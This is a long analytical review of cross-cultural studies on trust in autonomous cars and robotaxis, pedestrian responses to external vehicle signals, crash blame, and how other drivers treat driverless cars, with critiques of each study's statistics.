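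Du, Tilbury and colleagues (2018), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Trust Building in Autonomous Vehicles*, made this prediction when they set out the plan for an online experiment. Participants would imagine being the driver of a Level 3 car and watch four videos filmed from the driver's seat of a simulator:

- The car gives no explanation.
- The car explains its action 7 seconds beforehand.
- The car explains its action within 1 second afterwards.
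- The car explains its action 7 seconds beforehand and asks the driver to approve or reject it.

Each video would contain three surprises, drawn from other drivers' behaviour, police vehicles and unexpected route changes. After each one, participants would rate their trust, anxiety and how much they liked the car. The researchers expected people from high-context cultures, such as the Chinese, to trust the silent car most, and people from low-context cultures, such as Americans, to trust the car that explained its actions beforehand.

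Robert, Du and Yang (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers’ Trust*, reported an experiment with the same four conditions and 118 participants, and the results contradicted the prediction. People from higher-context cultures trusted and liked the car more than people from lower-context cultures did, but only when it gave explanations. The difference was larger when the car asked for permission. The researchers mention no cultural difference in anxiety in their summary.

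A habit of agreeing is an unlikely cause, because it would also have raised the high-context participants' ratings of the silent car. But the finding isn't a comparison of Americans and Chinese, because the plan uses a 20-item questionnaire to measure how high-context each person's culture is. That is better than assuming that everyone from China thinks alike, but it doesn't show how much the two countries differ. Participants also judged videos on a screen. Unlike robotaxi passengers, Level 3 drivers might have to take the wheel, which gives them an extra reason to want advance warning.

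In an earlier simulator experiment, *Look Who's Talking Now*, 32 participants experienced the same four conditions. Trust and preference were higher when the car explained its actions beforehand, but anxiety and mental workload did not differ. An explanation may therefore improve people's opinion of the car without making them calmer in it. These outcomes are also mostly people's opinions of the car, and the experiment didn't compare countries.

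#### Why has the car stopped?

Many passengers in mainland robotaxis told Deng and He that they wanted more explanations, although they should want few if Hall's theory applies. Most wanted them when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. One passenger had heard the same announcement each time, that the traffic was a bit complex. Another saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what it meant. A third sat for perhaps 10 or 20 minutes while his robotaxi and another one faced each other at a turn. His screen showed only that there was a car ahead, and he assumed that the other car's screen showed the same.

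Riders wanted to know what the car had detected, how long they would wait and whether they could change the route. Some also wanted reassurance, because being alone in a stationary car is frightening. Only a few wanted a running commentary on lane changes and acceleration. Wanting a reason for a sudden stop doesn't seem specific to Chinese riders, and the evidence gives no reason to show riders less information on the mainland than in the United States.

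### When the car asks the driver to take over

A Level 3 car may prompt its driver to take over driving, which researchers call a takeover request. Experiments on these requests can record drivers' behaviour, such as whether they brake in time, as well as their opinions.

In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) tested 80 German and Chinese drivers in a simulator. Takeover requests lowered their trust only temporarily, and both groups trusted the system more after the drive than before. But the Chinese drivers reported significantly more mistrust than the Germans. The researchers concluded that trust and mistrust are separate attitudes. Someone can believe that a system usually works and still watch for failures, so mainlanders' enthusiasm in opinion polls is compatible with wariness behind the wheel.

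Drivers' trust ratings did not correlate with the behavioural measures of trust. With 80 people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31, so it could have missed a weaker link but would probably have detected a strong one. This is a reason for caution about the studies of driving style and explanations, which rely only on ratings.

*Take-Over Time* (Strle, Xing and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers in Slovenia and the United States. Some were busy with a task such as dialling a number or choosing a playlist when they were asked to take over driving. The groups responded quite differently.

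| First response to the request | Slovenia (18 drivers) | United States (20 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Braked | 11, of whom 7 crashed | 14, of whom 6 crashed |
| Steered | 7, of whom 4 crashed | None |
| Did nothing | None | 6, all of whom crashed |

Three in five drivers crashed in each country, but all seven drivers who steered were Slovenian, and all those who failed to respond were American. If the two groups were equally likely to steer, the chance that all seven would be Slovenian is about 1 in 400. The groups also differed in age, which could account for some or all of the difference in how they responded. The Slovenians averaged 26 and none was over 39, while the Americans averaged 41 and half of them were between 46 and 57.

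These two experiments have too few countries in common to compare Americans with Chinese. Doing so would require assuming that German and Slovenian drivers are interchangeable and that the tasks in the two simulators were equally difficult.

#### Passengers who can't take over

Many people want to be able to take control of an autonomous vehicle, though passengers in the back of a robotaxi can't. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were just as likely to want this as people who hadn't. In Kennedys' 2019 poll, large majorities in all three places wanted motorists to be able to take control, so this seems to be one of the few preferences they share.

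Robotaxis offer much less than that. Just Auto's *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi* describes a redesigned interface where passengers can ask a voice assistant to pull the car over, but the assistant can't otherwise change the car's movement or route. In mainland China, Deng and He's interviewees could adjust the music and air conditioning by voice, but couldn't choose a different route or add a stop to buy a bottle of water.

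The researchers experienced an emergency themselves when one of their robotaxis began driving abnormally slowly. The first author panicked and wanted to get out, but couldn't see an emergency button. She eventually noticed a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver then stopped the car, but nobody explained afterwards what had happened.

On other rides, the pair found contradictory instructions for opening the door. A safety video told passengers to press an emergency button, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. In Pony.ai's cars, an SOS button was in an inconspicuous spot above the front passenger seat, and the pair could find no explanation of it in the car. One interviewee wanted a physical button that would work without a network connection. These are first-hand observations of actual cars, and a company could act on them without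 knowing anything about its passengers' culture.

### Pleasure, practicality and cars that read faces

Sauer, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Automated Vehicle Interiors for Different Cultures*, asked 28 experts what Level 4 self-driving vehicles should offer in China, Germany and the United States. The experts leaned towards pleasure-oriented (hedonic) design for China and practical (pragmatic) design for Germany, with the United States in between.

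This is a small survey of professional opinion, with about nine experts for each of the three countries if they were spread evenly. No passengers rated the interiors. People who have spent their careers in the car industry may know their customers well, but they may also repeat what the industry already believes about them.

In *What If Your Car Would Care?* (2020), Braun, Li and colleagues had 32 German and 33 Chinese owners of premium cars, aged 25 to 50, sit in a parked car and try 20 features that use emotion detection. A camera read the participants' facial expressions, and a hidden experimenter simulated the voice recognition. The features included a route chosen because earlier drivers were in a good mood on it, a display of the baby's emotional state, music playlists to suit the driver's mood and a camera that takes a selfie when the driver smiles. Participants rated each feature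 after trying it and said whether they would want it in a future car. The study used an ordinary car with a driver, so the results may not carry over to robotaxis.

Both groups liked the navigation features best, and for most features they rated practical quality about as high as pleasure, or higher. These results don't fit a simple contrast between Chinese riders who want pleasure and German riders who want practicality. The groups did differ on social features, with the Chinese participants significantly keener on selfies, sharing photos of the view and a display of the passengers' moods. Some of them said the mood display would help them look after everyone in the car. Only 20% of the Germans approved of the selfie feature.

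Braun and colleagues attribute these differences to China's more collectivist culture, but the groups also differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were younger, drove more luxurious cars, and were more likely to have children under 16 (22 of 33, compared with 14 of 32 Germans). Having children probably helps explain why the Chinese participants ranked the family features second and the Germans ranked them third. No feature had clearly negative ratings in either country. The researchers suspected that novelty had made participants rate the features generously, even though they had told interviewers to press for criticism when participants seemed doubtful.

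The study's conclusion that Chinese users had more reservations than Germans about sharing emotional data rests on weak evidence. After trying the features, 27 of 33 Chinese participants (82%) and 29 of 32 Germans (91%) said they would share this data with the manufacturer. Six Chinese participants and three Germans refused, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could also easily explain the study's finding that trying the features made people more willing to share, since only one more Chinese participant and two more Germans agreed at the end than at the beginning.

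Some of the robotaxi passengers Deng and He interviewed wanted games, television or a virtual companion, but many requests were practical, such as better stopping places, accurate waiting times and help with emergencies. Interviewees valued the car as a semi-private space where nobody would smoke, talk too much or refuse to open a window, and most were indifferent to its cameras. Americans also seem to prefer having the car to themselves. In the American survey, about 25% of adults would be comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 16% who would be comfortable sharing one with strangers, according to Batur and Pendyala.

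It may be better to let people choose these features themselves than to set them by nationality. Braun and colleagues found differences between men and women as well as between countries, and recommended letting customers try a wide range of features and keep the ones they like. If a manufacturer set the display by country, some Chinese drivers would be shown selfies they don't want, while younger Germans who want selfies wouldn't get them.

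### Comparing American and mainland riders

American riders seem satisfied. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports an average satisfaction of 8.53 out of 10, to which the vehicle's technology contributed most. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. As in Pew's poll, though, the riders may have already liked the cars before riding in them. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader felt more comfortable in a Waymo than in their own Tesla, and another expected to have a panic attack on the highway but felt safe.

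The contrast between these warm reports and the mainland complaints about timid driving is weak evidence that Chinese riders want a bolder car. Deng and He asked their passengers directly about drawbacks, while a satisfaction score or a reader's letter may not mention them. The mainland interviewees also praised the cars for following the rules and sparing them arguments with drivers.

Passengers also come from different groups. In the United States, 12.6% of people in the highest-income households had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 3.4% in the lowest, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one. Deng and He's interviewees were all between 19 and 29, and low prices were one of their main reasons for trying the service. One said a trip that cost around 30 yuan by taxi cost seven or eight with Apollo Go. Fares can change quickly, however. The researchers'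 own first rides cost only a few yuan, but later ones approached twice the price of ordinary ride-hailing. Riders who put up with a slow car because it is cheap may be much less patient once it costs more than a taxi.

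## Do pedestrians understand an autonomous car's signals in the same way?

In a virtual-reality experiment, a pulsing band of light helped Americans and Germans recognise that an autonomous car was going to stop for them, but it had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people in Shanghai. The experiment was too small to show that the Chinese pedestrians differed from the others. In all three countries, more people misjudged a car that was *not* going to stop when it showed a signal than when it showed none. Later work with Chinese and German participants suggests that some signals, especially ones copied from ordinary traffic signs, appeal to people in both countries.

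### What external signals replace

An autonomous car's external signals take the place of a driver's gestures and eye contact. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, cites research in which 84% of people in crossing situations tried to make eye contact. In a robotaxi, there is either nobody to look back at them or a front-seat passenger who isn't driving, which may be even more confusing.

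Pedestrians also watch the car itself to see whether it slows down and whether its nose dips as it brakes. An autonomous car still gives these cues, but it may brake earlier or harder than a human driver would, so people can misread them.

Designers have proposed several kinds of external signal to fill the gap:

- strips or bands of light that change colour, pulse or sweep to one side
- displays with a symbol, a few words or a face
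- symbols or stripes projected onto the road
- sounds, sometimes aimed at one person
- exaggerated movement, such as a deeper dip when the car brakes
- messages away from the car, on a phone, in augmented-reality glasses or in lights set into the road

Any of these devices can show what the car intends to do, whether it has detected a pedestrian, or its current state, such as its speed or whether it is driving itself. An egocentric message describes the car's own action ("I am braking"), while an allocentric message gives the pedestrian advice ("You can cross"). Advice is riskier because the car's software controls whether the car stops but may fail to predict what a cyclist in the next lane will do.

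Some researchers doubt that autonomous cars need external signals. In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) describe a critique by de Winter and Dodou, who asked whether these signals are a gimmick. One of their objections is that people in ordinary traffic often can't tell whom a signal is meant for. If a car flashes "You can cross" while one person waits on each side of the road, both people may start crossing, or both may keep waiting.

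### The same street in Mountain View, Mannheim and Shanghai

A study published in 2019 used the same BMW pedestrian simulator in Mountain View, California; Mannheim, Germany; and Shanghai. The 82 participants wore headsets and stood beside a virtual street while an autonomous BMW approached from the left at about 40 km/h. The car either braked to let them cross or drove on. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew which it would do. The scene then froze, and they gave their answer and said how sure they were.

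In some trials, a white light band on the car pulsed slowly if the car was going to give way and rapidly if it wasn't. In others, a display behind the windscreen showed a car at a stop line for giving way, or an open hand to tell the pedestrian to stay back. The rest had no signal. Each person judged 15 approaches across a zebra crossing, an unmarked two-lane street and a car park. The car never drove through the zebra crossing, because that would have broken the law.

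When the car gave way, the light band raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 87% in the United States and from 64% to 86% in Germany. The icon didn't significantly improve accuracy in any country, and the light band didn't in Shanghai, although people there answered faster with either signal than without one. In interviews afterwards, some Chinese participants said they had taken the slow pulsing for a warning or decoration.

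When the car drove on, the signals made answers less accurate. Without a signal, at least 93% of answers were right in every country, presumably because a car that keeps coming at 40 km/h looks like it won't stop. The icon lowered accuracy from 93% to 69% in the United States, and the light band lowered it from 97% to 83% in Germany. In Shanghai, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 82% with the light band and 80% with the icon. The overall effect of the signals there was significant, but neither signal differed significantly from no signal after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

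The German figures show what the light band was doing.

| How often Germans said the car would give way | No signal | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| When it did give way | 64% | 86% |
| When it drove on | 3% | 17% |

The light band made Germans more likely to say that the car would stop, whether or not it was going to. Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell two situations apart from a general leaning towards one answer. The usual measure of ability, d′, converts both percentages to standard deviations on the normal curve and takes the difference. It comes to 0.36 − (−1.88) = 2.24 without a signal and 1.08 − (−0.95) = 2.03 with the light band. On this measure, the Germans were no better at telling the two cars apart when the band was there. What changed was their caution. (The comparison is rough, since the car only ever drove on in two of the three settings.)

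A pedestrian who wrongly thinks the car will stop may step in front of it, which is much worse than losing a few seconds by wrongly thinking it won't. The researchers therefore recommended that a car show a signal only when it is already doing something safe, such as stopping.

The signals' benefit when the car gave way may also come partly from their timing. The signal came on when the car was 40 metres away, but the car didn't start to brake until about 1.8 seconds later, at 20 metres. In the trials without a signal, anyone who pressed the button during those 1.8 seconds had no sign that the car would stop. In one of her own later experiments, Wesseling switched the signals on when the car began to brake, to remove this head start.

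### Was the Chinese result cultural?

The researchers offered two explanations for the Shanghai result. Both signals were developed in Germany, so their meaning may not have been clear to Chinese pedestrians. Earlier research had found that few drivers in China give way, so pedestrians there may rarely expect a car to stop and may pay less attention to a signal that it will.

Both explanations are plausible, but the statistics can't establish a cultural difference to explain. The researchers analysed each country separately and found a significant benefit in two countries and no significant benefit in the third. This doesn't show that the benefit differed between countries. To show that, they would have had to analyse the groups together and test whether the light band's effect depended on the country.

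Such a test would probably have missed a real difference. The reported statistics imply that about 29 Americans, 30 Germans and 22 Chinese took part. The American benefit was about 0.66 standard deviations of the difference between each person's scores with and without the band. With groups of 29 and 22, the difference in benefit must be at least 2.8 × √(1/29 + 1/22) = 0.79 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the American benefit, so the test would often have missed the difference even if the Chinese had gained nothing.

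The German benefit was smaller, at about 0.46. If the Chinese participants had benefited as much, a group of 22 would have shown a significant result only about half the time. The differences between conditions in the Shanghai data were small, so a large benefit there is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

The average also hides differences between settings in Shanghai. Without a signal, the share of correct answers varied a lot, from highest at the zebra crossing to lowest in the car park, but with a signal it was similar everywhere. The signals therefore seem to have helped Chinese participants in the car park, where nobody has a clear right of way, and made little difference where the road layout already made the answer clear. This fits the idea that people use signals when they lack better cues, and it doesn't require Chinese participants to read lights differently from others.

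The scenes weren't identical either. At the American zebra crossing, the researchers added a traffic guard who was ready to stop the approaching car. The guard was there in every trial in that setting, so his presence alone can't explain the difference between trials with and without a signal. The light band also helped Americans in the two settings that had no guard. But the icon helped them only at the zebra crossing, where the guard made a picture of a stopping car much easier to interpret.

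### Four studies of what people prefer

Wesseling's thesis contains four studies of external signals. Volkswagen printed it, and it carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not necessarily the company's.

| Study | Participants | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences (online videos) | 251 in China, 239 in Germany, 220 in the US | Seven types of signal |
| Message coding (virtual reality) | 30 in China, 29 in Germany | Two light strips, two displays, two sounds, no signal |
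| Learned and innate cues (virtual reality) | 35 in China, 42 in Germany | Five visual designs, no signal |
| Branding (online videos) | 125 in China, 125 in Germany | One symbol at five levels of branding |

Only the first study included Americans. All four relied mainly on ratings, such as how strongly people agreed that a signal "communicates in an intuitive manner". None reported how often people mistook a car that was driving on for one that was stopping, so they can't show whether the signals people liked were also safe.

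#### Seven types of signal in three countries

The first study compared seven signals: a display on the front of the car, an LED bar, an exaggerated dip of the car's body, a directed beam of sound, a smart assistant on a phone or in another car, lights set into the road, and augmented reality. Participants watched a video of each and rated it on seven-point scales. The average usability rating across the signals was 5.37 in China, 4.27 in the United States and 3.50 in Germany.

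A gap that large across every item could reflect enthusiasm or a habit of agreeing, so how each country ranked the signals is more informative. The usability rankings were much the same in every country, with the display first, followed by road lights and augmented reality. The countries differed more on which signals would work as a warning in a dangerous situation. Americans and Germans clearly preferred the display, while the Chinese rated it about the same as road lights, augmented reality and sound.

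People in all three countries also preferred a car that reports its own behaviour to one that gives advice, by 58% to 42% in China, 63% to 37% in Germany and 61% to 39% in the United States. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance. The countries differed more in what information people wanted. Chinese participants rated the car's current speed among the most welcome things it could show, while Americans and Germans were much less interested in it. Germans particularly valued knowing that the car had detected them and was giving way.

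Wesseling measured each participant on Hofstede's dimensions and looked for outliers, to check that each group was representative of its national culture. Removing people whose values were unusual for their country may have made the countries look more distinct than they are. Only 42 of the original 752 participants were dropped for any reason, so the effect can't have been large.

#### Symbols, faces and tones

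In the second study, each person wore a headset and played both a pedestrian at a crossing and a driver at a junction. The virtual street imitated local traffic in each country. The light strip was either white or coloured, and the display showed either a traffic symbol or a face that began to smile. The sound was a short series of tones that ended higher or lower than it began.

Germans rated the symbol well above everything else, and they rated the face and the coloured strip as more intuitive than no signal. The Chinese group rated none of the signals significantly better than a car without one. The third study had the same result.

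| "Communicates in an intuitive manner" (1 to 7) | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Second study: no signal | 5.32 | 2.80 |
| Second study: traffic symbol | 6.02 | 6.09 |
| Third study: no signal | 5.43 | 4.37 |
| Third study: traffic sign | 6.05 | 5.95 |

The two groups gave the symbols almost the same rating. They disagreed about the car that showed nothing, which the Chinese participants already considered fairly intuitive. Their ratings could therefore rise by less than two points on the scale, while the German ratings in the second study could rise by more than four.

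The third study avoids this problem because participants also ranked the six designs from best to worst. The Chinese participants gave the car without a signal an average rank of 5.92 out of 6, so at least nine in ten must have put it last. The Germans gave it 5.11. The Chinese participants did think the signals were an improvement, but this didn't show in their ratings. A designer who had only the ratings might wrongly conclude that Chinese pedestrians don't care whether a car has a signal.

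#### Learned and innate cues

The third study compared signals based on conventions that people learn with signals based on reactions that they share from birth. The learned signals were a walking figure or arrow like those on traffic signs, stripes like a road marking, and a simple moving light like a turn indicator. The signals based on innate reactions were a cluster of dots that moved in the direction of travel, and a pair of eyes with a mouth that began to smile.

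People in both countries ranked the traffic sign first, the road marking second and the face third. The moving dots relied on a universal human response to motion rather than on a symbol from the driving test, and over the whole sample, people found them less intuitive than no signal at all (4.32 against 4.90).

The walking figure may work well in China and Germany because people in both countries learned the same symbol. According to Colley and colleagues, Joisten and others found in an online video experiment that a "walking person" signal had a consistent effect on Chinese and German participants' willingness to cross and trust in the car. Neither result shows that Americans would respond the same way. The walking figure on American pedestrian signals is white, while Wesseling's symbol turned green.

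The Germans' ratings depended more on whether they were drivers or pedestrians. As drivers, they rated the road marking 6.24 for intuitiveness, but as pedestrians only 4.29. In the second study, they liked the smiling face much better as pedestrians (5.37) than as drivers (3.44). The Chinese participants' ratings did not differ significantly between roles in either study. The samples are small, though, and 88% of the Germans in the third study were men, compared with 51% of the Chinese, so an apparent national difference in preferences could be a gender difference.

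Signals may also speed up decisions, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the second study, drivers decided about half a second faster with a rising tone than with no signal. In the third, one group decided more than a second and a half faster with every signal than without, while the other was no faster. It is unclear which group was which, because the text of the thesis gives an average of 6.99 seconds for the Chinese drivers and 4.79 for the Germans, while the accompanying table implies the reverse.

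#### A carmaker's signature

Carmakers already use the shape of their headlights to make their cars recognisable, and they may want to do the same with external signals. For the fourth study, Wesseling put a pedestrian symbol in the car's grille and redrew it in five steps, from a plain figure to one made up entirely of diamond shapes representing a brand's house style.

People rated the signal worse the more branding it had. Its intuitiveness score fell from 6.09 for the plain figure to 5.60 with light branding and about 4.9 with the two heaviest versions. Even light branding significantly lowered Germans' ratings, but Chinese participants rated the plain and lightly branded figures about the same. Wesseling recommends leaving branding out of a universal design but suggests that carmakers might accept light branding, since it didn't change how long people took to decide to cross.

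That last finding is weak support because, in the videos that counted, the car always stopped and then waited, so people could take as long as they liked to work out what a diamond-shaped figure meant. On a real street, taking longer to understand the signal might matter most when the car behind hasn't stopped.

### Repeated encounters in the United States and Germany

Most experiments test people's first reaction to an unfamiliar signal. Colley and colleagues tested people on three days within a week. In one study, 24 people in Germany crossed a virtual street wearing a headset. In the others, a total of 28 people in Germany and the United States crossed using a mouse and keyboard in a downloaded program. A cyan strip on the bumper pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield and stayed dark when it wasn't, much as the researchers in the three-city experiment had recommended.

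Repeated encounters with the signal raised people's trust, understanding and sense of safety, and lowered their mental effort. These benefits were consistent across the two countries. The Americans tended to take more risks when crossing and reported less mental effort.

With only 28 participants, the experiment could have found "consistent" results even if the countries differed. If the participants were split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the countries only if that difference was larger than about one standard deviation. The American and German results in the three-city experiment were also similar, which makes the finding more believable.

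Colley and colleagues got significantly different results from the headset and the browser, and conclude that researchers can't compare the two directly. This is a problem for comparing Wesseling's online studies with her virtual-reality ones, or for combining an American browser study with a Chinese headset study.

They chose the United States and Germany because the two traffic cultures are fairly similar, and reasoned that any differences would be larger between countries whose traffic cultures differ more. That assumption may be correct, but the rankings from China and Germany suggest that people from very different traffic cultures agree on some questions.

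### How people cross the road

A pedestrian's response to a signal also depends on how they are used to crossing. Wesseling cites research showing that Chinese pedestrians accept shorter gaps in traffic than Germans do, and that Chinese drivers brake later and harder. An analysis of dashcam footage found that pedestrians crossed fastest in China, at 1.69 metres per second. At that speed, someone crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 2.9 seconds, and a car doing 40 km/h travels about nine metres in the extra time. Software tuned to pedestrians in one country could therefore misjudge when pedestrians in another will be out of the way.

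In the branding study, Chinese participants took an average of 13.95 seconds to press the button for crossing, while Germans took 7.54. One might have expected the Chinese participants to be quicker, since Chinese pedestrians walk fast and accept short gaps. The car in the video started braking after one second and stopped 7.94 seconds later. If timing began when the video started, the average German decided to cross while the car was still rolling at about 6 km/h, and the average Chinese participant decided five seconds after it had stopped.

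A few very slow responses could have raised the Chinese average, and pressing a button at a screen isn't the same as crossing a road. But the pattern makes sense if people are used to drivers who don't give way. They learn to take a gap quickly and not to rely on a car that seems to be slowing down. The Chinese participants waited longer even though they rated the signals higher than the Germans did for making them feel safe (5.44 against 4.86).

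#### Other people at the kerb

Almost all these experiments put one pedestrian in front of one car, but on a busy street people also watch each other. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested the influence of other pedestrians with 15 people in Alcalá de Henares in Spain and 15 in Sydney. Participants wore a headset and a motion-capture suit and walked across a virtual crossing among computer-controlled pedestrians, who either waited until the car had stopped, stepped out while it was braking, or crossed before it began to brake. The car braked gently, braked hard, or failed to stop in time.

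Participants tended to cross in the same gap as the group. Reckless pedestrians in the group made them feel less safe, but the Spanish still stepped out earlier when the others did, even when the car didn't yield. The Australians did so only when the car braked gently. In most versions, the Spanish entered the lane while the car was further away. The researchers interpreted this as a greater willingness to take risks, since it wasn't yet clear what the car would do.

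Nationality is a poor label for these two groups because nine of the 15 people in Sydney were of Asian origin. The two sites also used different headsets. Australians are used to traffic on the left and Spaniards to traffic on the right. The experiment was meant to be identical at both sites, which suggests that both groups saw the same scene. If so, one group faced a car on the unfamiliar side of the road, which could make anyone hesitate.

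Other pedestrians probably affect how people respond to a car's external signals. Someone in a crowd may never look at the light on the bumper because the people in front have already started walking. A signal could also affect a crowd differently from a lone pedestrian if one person misreads it and others follow them into the road.

#### No one from Hong Kong

None of these experiments tested people in Hong Kong. Colley and colleagues knew of only two earlier cross-cultural experiments on external signals, both with Chinese and German participants. They overlooked the three-city experiment and Wesseling's first study, which had appeared by 2020, but those didn't include Hong Kong either.

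Researchers can't assume that people in Hong Kong will respond like those in Shanghai, because most of the signals that did well are based on what people see on local streets, and Hong Kong's streets differ from the mainland's. In the three-city experiment the car approached from the left, so a fair replication in Hong Kong, where traffic keeps left, would have to mirror the scene. A display with words would need traditional characters and English in Hong Kong, and simplified characters on the mainland.

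The extra sign on the Airport Island test cars shows only that a test is under way, so it doesn't help someone at the kerb tell whether the car is about to stop.

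## How do people respond to crashes and to robotaxis on their own streets?

Drivers in China and South Korea say they would take advantage of an autonomous car more readily than of a human driver, and people in both countries hold a robotaxi's passenger more responsible for a crash than a taxi's passenger. No published experiment seems to have compared the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China on either point. News outlets have reported attacks on Waymo's cars in American cities and, in Wuhan, complaints from taxi drivers and a breakdown that stranded passengers in traffic. These reports show that robotaxis have met hostility in both the United States and mainland China, but they can't show where it is greater.

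### News of a fatal crash, read in Britain and Hong Kong

Few people have seen an autonomous car crash, so most form their impressions from the news. In *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, Wong (2019) tested how much the wording of a report matters. The study gave 400 British and 200 Hong Kong drivers one of two invented reports in which an autonomous car kills a pedestrian, Jordan Brown, who has run into the road. The subjective version focused on Brown, who was on her way to a job interview and apparently trying to pick up a document. The factual version described the car's radar and mapping and gave made-up statistics, such as a 22% fall in accidents and some 55,000 lives saved.

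The drivers then rated five statements, such as "Autonomous vehicles are dangerous", which Wong combined into a safety score from 1 to 5. The average was 2.72 after the subjective report and 2.90 after the factual one, a gap of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. British and Hong Kong drivers' scores did not differ significantly. With samples of this size, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between the two nationalities would probably have been significant.

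Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, and Wong concludes that people are less forgiving of autonomous vehicles. The experiment can't support that, because everyone read about a death before rating the cars and no one read about a crash with a human driver.

The drivers also filled in a ten-question scale of optimism about technology, but it worked badly in Hong Kong. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a scale's questions go together, was 0.73 for the British drivers and 0.47 for the Hong Kong drivers, and researchers usually want it above 0.7. The questions may not measure one attitude in both places.

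In the second part, 399 drivers imagined a two-lane road with a truck blocking either their lane or the oncoming one. The oncoming car was either autonomous or driven by a person. They rated ten statements about what they would do, and the type of car made an overall difference to only one of them. When the oncoming car was autonomous, drivers were more inclined to keep going because they had the right of way (2.73, against 2.38 when a person was driving). Nationality made a difference to six statements.

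| Statement | Who agreed more | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| I would be annoyed if the other car didn't let me out | British | 9% |
| I would wait for a clear gap | Hong Kong | 9% |
| I would nudge out to make the other car let me through | British | 7% |
| The blocked car should be able to ask me to let it out | British | 6% |
| The other car should keep moving, since it has the right of way | Hong Kong | 3% |
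| I would keep driving if I saw a gap behind me | Hong Kong | 1% |

Wong counts the Hong Kong drivers as more considerate on all but the last and attributes this to collectivism. A habit of agreeing can't explain the differences, because the Hong Kong drivers agreed more than the British with some statements and less with others. But the differences were mostly the same whether the other car was autonomous or not, so they describe general road manners. They don't support Wong's further conclusion that people in Hong Kong are more positive about autonomous vehicles than the British. If anything, Hong Kong drivers were slightly more annoyed when an autonomous car wouldn't let them out than when a human driver wouldn't (2.51 against 2.38), while British drivers were not.

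### Who gets the blame?

When a person and a car share the driving and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports this from an experiment in which almost 5,000 people judged such accidents. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts this result with work by Franklin and others, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. It concludes that whether the human or the machine gets more blame depends on the comparison. It also cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm a machine had caused, but expected the developers to pay more.

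Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, found that people held both the test driver of an autonomous vehicle and its manufacturer responsible, but the driver more so. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, American prosecutors similarly charged the operator in the driver's seat and brought no criminal case against the company.

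Control seems to explain part of this. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that the more of the driving the car did, the less responsibility people assigned to the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. When the driver and system of a Level 3 car jointly caused a crash, people wanted the driver and manufacturer to share responsibility. The researchers argue that compensation law should shift its focus from the driver to control.

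*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that most people assign more responsibility to a robotaxi passenger than to someone in the back of an ordinary taxi, even though neither controls the car. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, the researchers described the same injury to a pedestrian and varied whether the person in the car was the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi, or a passenger in a taxi with a driver. Participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the taxi passenger, though no more in control, because they thought anyone who chooses a driverless car ought to foresee what it might do.

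The pattern held among both Chinese and South Korean participants, whether or not they imagined themselves as the occupant. The result is solid for those two countries, but researchers usually class both as collectivist, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with Americans or people in Hong Kong. The pattern is compatible with the survey in which most Wuhan residents wanted the taxi company to be responsible for accidents. The experiments compare blame between passengers, and a robotaxi passenger can receive more than a taxi passenger while the company receives most of it.

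### Do drivers treat autonomous cars worse than human drivers?

Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, summarises four studies that Liu carried out with various co-authors.

| What participants reported | Participants | Autonomous car compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to bully the other car | 495 in China, 503 in South Korea | More |
| Judgement of a car that brakes hard in front of another | 956, country not stated | Milder, if the question names the victim |
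| Anger at annoying driving | 622, country not stated | More |
| Intention to be polite | Country not stated | No difference |

In the first study, bullying meant any improper or violent behaviour intended to damage or obstruct another vehicle. Each driver read eleven scenes, such as getting stuck behind a slow car, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do something like overtake on the wrong side. Half the drivers read that the other car was autonomous. Chinese drivers reported more aggressive intentions than Korean drivers.

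People who liked autonomous vehicles were only slightly less willing to bully them. Among the Chinese drivers, the correlation between attitude and intention was −0.165, so attitude accounted for under 3% of the variation. Among the Koreans, the two were not significantly linked. Mainlanders' enthusiasm in the polls therefore poorly predicts how they will drive around a robotaxi. The passengers Deng and He interviewed complained that other drivers bullied the car by cutting in front of it because it would brake.

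One reason may be that bullying a machine feels less wrong. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed participants a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of another. Participants judged this behaviour more acceptable, less risky and less immoral when the victim was an autonomous car, but only if the question mentioned the victim.

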